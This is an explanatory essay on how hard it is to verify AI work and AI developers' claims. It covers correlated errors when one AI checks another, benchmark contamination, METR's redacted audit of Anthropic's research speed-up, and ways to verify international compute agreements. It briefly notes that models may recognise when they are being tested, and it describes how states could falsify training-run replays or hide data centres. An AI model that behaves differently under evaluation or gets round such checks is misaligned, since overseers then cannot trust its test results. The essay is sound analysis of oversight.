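Using a second AI system as the checker costs far less than hiring an expert, but it works less well when the two systems make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

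Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the checker approves every correct answer. If the checker misses one error in ten, 1% of all answers will be wrong and approved. If it shares most of the assistant's blind spots and misses six errors in ten, 6% will be. Adding a third similar system may barely reduce that, although three approvals look more convincing than one. The flaw that lean4lean copied from the official kernel created the same kind of shared blind spot in software far simpler than a language model.

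### A model of cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this problem. They sort tasks by the cost of automating them and the cost of having a person verify the result:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

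The danger lies in the Runaway Risk Zone, where companies have a reason to use unchecked AI output. Suppose an AI system can do either of two jobs for $5. The first is to find a flight that meets a traveller's conditions, and the traveller can confirm the price and times in a minute. The second is to summarise 200 studies for a company deciding whether to sell a drug to older patients. An expert would need 40 hours to check that summary, which would cost $4,000 at $100 an hour.

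If one summary in 20 contains an error that does $200,000 of harm, an unchecked summary does $10,000 of harm on average, so a $4,000 check that reliably finds the error is worth paying for. But if patients bear nine-tenths of the harm, the company expects to lose only $1,000 by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they want liability rules that make companies bear it.

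They expect the gap to widen because computing gets cheaper while an expert's time doesn't. Automation may also reduce the supply of experts, since beginners learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over. They also warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence. These are predictions from a model rather than measurements, but they fit the paper's observation that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

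In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems when software can score every attempt. If so, AI is improving more slowly on the tasks where people most need to check its work.

### How far AI lowers the cost of checking

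Mathematics offers the best evidence that checking can get much faster too. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The agents used a great deal of computing, and Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores to confirm that the 13 million lines of code worked.

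AI-written formalisations have improved only recently. In May, researchers at Meta published AI-written formal versions of 26 textbooks, but the formal versions turned out to be full of errors. Independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's later work, which included formalising the classification of finite simple groups. During that formalisation, Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, so AI is now checking human claims as well as its own.

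These results weaken the assumption in Catalini and colleagues' model that human time sets the cost of checking, because it no longer does so for the steps of a proof. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, and the cost of that reading has fallen much less.

The same division applies to the drug summary. Software could check within minutes whether all 200 studies exist and whether every quotation matches its source, which would catch many of the problems the European journalists found. It would still take someone who knows the field to decide whether the summary gave too much weight to a badly designed trial or left out the one study that mattered.

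## Claims made about AI systems: test scores, audits and agreements between states

A drug company choosing an AI system to summarise studies can't check every summary the system will produce, so it will probably look at the system's scores on published tests. Those scores are also claims, often made by the company selling the system. Outsiders can sometimes rerun a test, but they can't rerun a training process that used thousands of chips in a locked building. It is even harder to confirm that a developer or a government isn't doing something.

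### What a test score can hide

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. If some of the questions were in a model's training text, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 questions on a 100-question test and can solve 60% of the rest. It will score about 72 (30 plus 42), but only about 60 on new questions of the same difficulty. This can happen without cheating, because benchmark questions circulate online and developers train on enormous amounts of web text.

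A developer can also mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it tests ten versions of a model that would each average 60 on such tests. Luck moves a score by about five points either way, so if the ten results are independent, the best will average about 67 or 68. Publishing only that score exaggerates the model's ability, even if the developer reports it accurately.

In April 2025 Meta advertised that its model Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site had ranked an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, a fact Meta disclosed in the small print of its announcement. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Outsiders could measure the gap because anyone could download the public version. When a model runs only on the developer's computers,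 outsiders have to trust that the model they are testing is the one advertised.

Keeping test questions secret makes contamination less likely. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's computers, so the test's owner has to trust the developer not to keep a copy. Readers can't check the questions for mistakes and have to trust the owner. Passing any test is also weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model may recognise that it is being tested.

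### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

No benchmark can measure how much AI is speeding up a company's own research, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. The speedup matters because if AI systems help build better ones quickly enough, people may have little time to find problems in one system before the next arrives.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's published list of the data, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing used, benchmark scores for unreleased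 models and forecasts for a future model.

METR decided on its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR was therefore auditing records that belonged to the company under examination, whereas an employer who looks up a receipt in the card records is relying on a bank. METR could compare the records with one another and question the people who made them, which would expose many mistakes and some exaggerations. It couldn't have ruled out a careful fabrication, though nothing suggests there was one.

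Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
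| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise no change in pace, but that the unreleased models make this view hard to defend.

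METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal polls on the company's chat system, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both numbers could be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

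Progress comes from more computing and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If those matter equally and only the work speeds up, tripling the pace takes nine times as much work (3²). Cotra estimates four to nine times at the start of an acceleration and perhaps ten by now, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. That is close to 12, but the match is weak support because staff voted with emoji and other reasonable assumptions would give quite different answers.

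### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company described its aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

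METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it. A reader can therefore see roughly where the gaps are:

| Claim | What METR could examine | What a reader can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic's scores for released and unreleased models | The published analysis, and the released models |
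| AI causes most of the current speed-up | Internal data and interviews | METR's conclusion, but not its main reasons |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | Internal data on possible bottlenecks | METR's conclusion |
| How Anthropic divides computing between safety and capabilities | Nothing conclusive, because Anthropic dropped this check midway | Nothing |

A British House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted version, but White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December 2026. White called the missing information highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

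Byrne is right that adding another confidential reader need not reveal anything to competitors, but it would only give the public a second group whose judgement it has to trust. Anthropic's reason is also plausible, because if the missing pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the problem the assessment was meant to measure.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

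In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

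METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

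If Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, it must have put the chance of exceeding two at less than half. "Not yet" was therefore its best guess, but the public version left out that it was a close call. Nothing in the published sentence was clearly false, so only someone who could compare the two versions could notice the omission.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's February report, which had used a staff survey to argue that Anthropic's models couldn't automate research. The report's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

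### How independent is the auditor?

Auditors who depend on a company for access have a reason not to annoy it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's interests are mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. News that a company is improving its products twice as fast may please investors but displease regulators.

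Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better for readers than those of the November assessment, although "model architecture" could still cover much of what explains faster progress.

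OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but writes that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

White's letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive now wants legislation to include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. METR's results suggest that such a limit would be hard to enforce. If the law allowed twice the old pace, a company could cite an analysis showing 1.1 times that pace while its regulator cited one showing 2.9 times, both based on the same benchmark scores.

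### Checking what another country trains

Computing is easier to measure than AI progress, so proposals for agreements between states tend to focus on computing. The fullest set is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which covers activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier has to confirm both that a state used its declared computing as it described and that it has no undeclared computing large enough to matter.

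Digital evidence, such as logs, mainly helps with declared computing. A hidden data centre produces no log that anyone else will see, so finding one takes physical evidence or people who know about it. The table sorts the main proposals by what a cheating state would have to falsify:

| Evidence | What the state must falsify | Main cost of doing so | Use outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
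| Buildings and power use | The purpose of a large site | Disguising the site or dividing it up | Satellites already watch large sites |
| Chip counts | Sales records and the chips' locations | Acquiring or making chips without a trace | Export controls restrict sales, but nobody keeps a full international count |
| Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | What inspectors see and staff tell them | Keeping every accomplice loyal | Precedents exist in other fields, including arms control |
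| Signed reports from chips | The chip's record of its own work | Defeating the chip's security or corrupting its supplier | Some chips have the features, for ordinary security |
| Data passing between chips | Traffic that fits the declared job | Imitating the job convincingly | Needs new or adapted devices |
| Replay of part of a training run | A record that gives the right results when rerun | Extra computing and misleading data | Technical problems remain unsolved |

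Ten thousand recent AI chips cost several hundred million dollars, which a large government could afford. With cooling and other equipment, they draw well over ten megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Plenty of ordinary factories use as much power, so a power reading alone doesn't reveal a secret AI project. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

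Whistleblowing requires no new technology. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. The real chances could be far lower in a country that punishes informers severely, and a programme to protect whistleblowers would have to overcome that. Whistleblowing will also become a weaker check if AI systems replace staff.

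### Replaying a training run

In a replay, the state keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the result with the state's record.

Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the state has falsified 50 of them. Replaying 60 intervals will find at least one falsified interval about 95% of the time, using roughly 6% of the run's computing. If the state needed to falsify only one interval, the same check would find it just 6% of the time. The verifier also has to allow for small differences, because repeating a computation on AI chips doesn't always give the same numbers. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to mislead a replay as an open research problem.

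A genuine record can still be incomplete, so the verifier has to check that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available in 90 days. If power meters can measure chip use only to within 10%, the declaration could omit up to 90,000 chip-days, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for the whole period.

Chips that sign a log of their own work could narrow that margin. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the least room for error. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware and software behind it, as Nikon's cameras showed, and the chip's owner may be a government with years to study it. Rival states would also have to trust whoever made the chip. External devices may be easier to agree on, because they can be fitted to existing chips and both sides can inspect them beforehand.

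### Would it work?

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification. They describe six largely independent layers: security features on chips, two kinds of outside device, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identify, and they expect the layers that depend on people to provide some assurance with little preparation. But they write that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. Many of the devices had yet to be built or tested under attack.

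The protection that six layers provide depends on how independent they are. If each has a 30% chance of catching a violation and all six are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one catches it. If the three technical layers succeed or fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, the chance is only 51%. Some of the layers seem likely to fail together. For example, a small and loyal team would defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

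Secrecy is probably the biggest political obstacle. Anthropic won't show an unredacted report to the legislature of a friendly country, and a government would have stronger reasons to keep a rival's inspectors away from its best models. The proposed solution is a device that analyses the data confidentially and reports only whether the state has kept to the rules. Both sides have to be sure that the device doesn't leak data and that nobody has tampered with it, so the proposals include small computing centres that both can physically guard. A state could also refuse to cooperate, but a treaty can count refusal as a violation.

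No inspection can solve the problem of better training methods. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given model every year. A job that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years, and if methods improved twice as fast it would take about 160, far below the scale these proposals cover. METR's finding that more computing didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration makes this more worrying. States could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

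Using a model widely also takes a lot of computing, even if training it took little. An agreement could therefore still restrict mass use after catching every training run had become too hard. It would do much less to constrain a state that needed only a few copies of a dangerous model.
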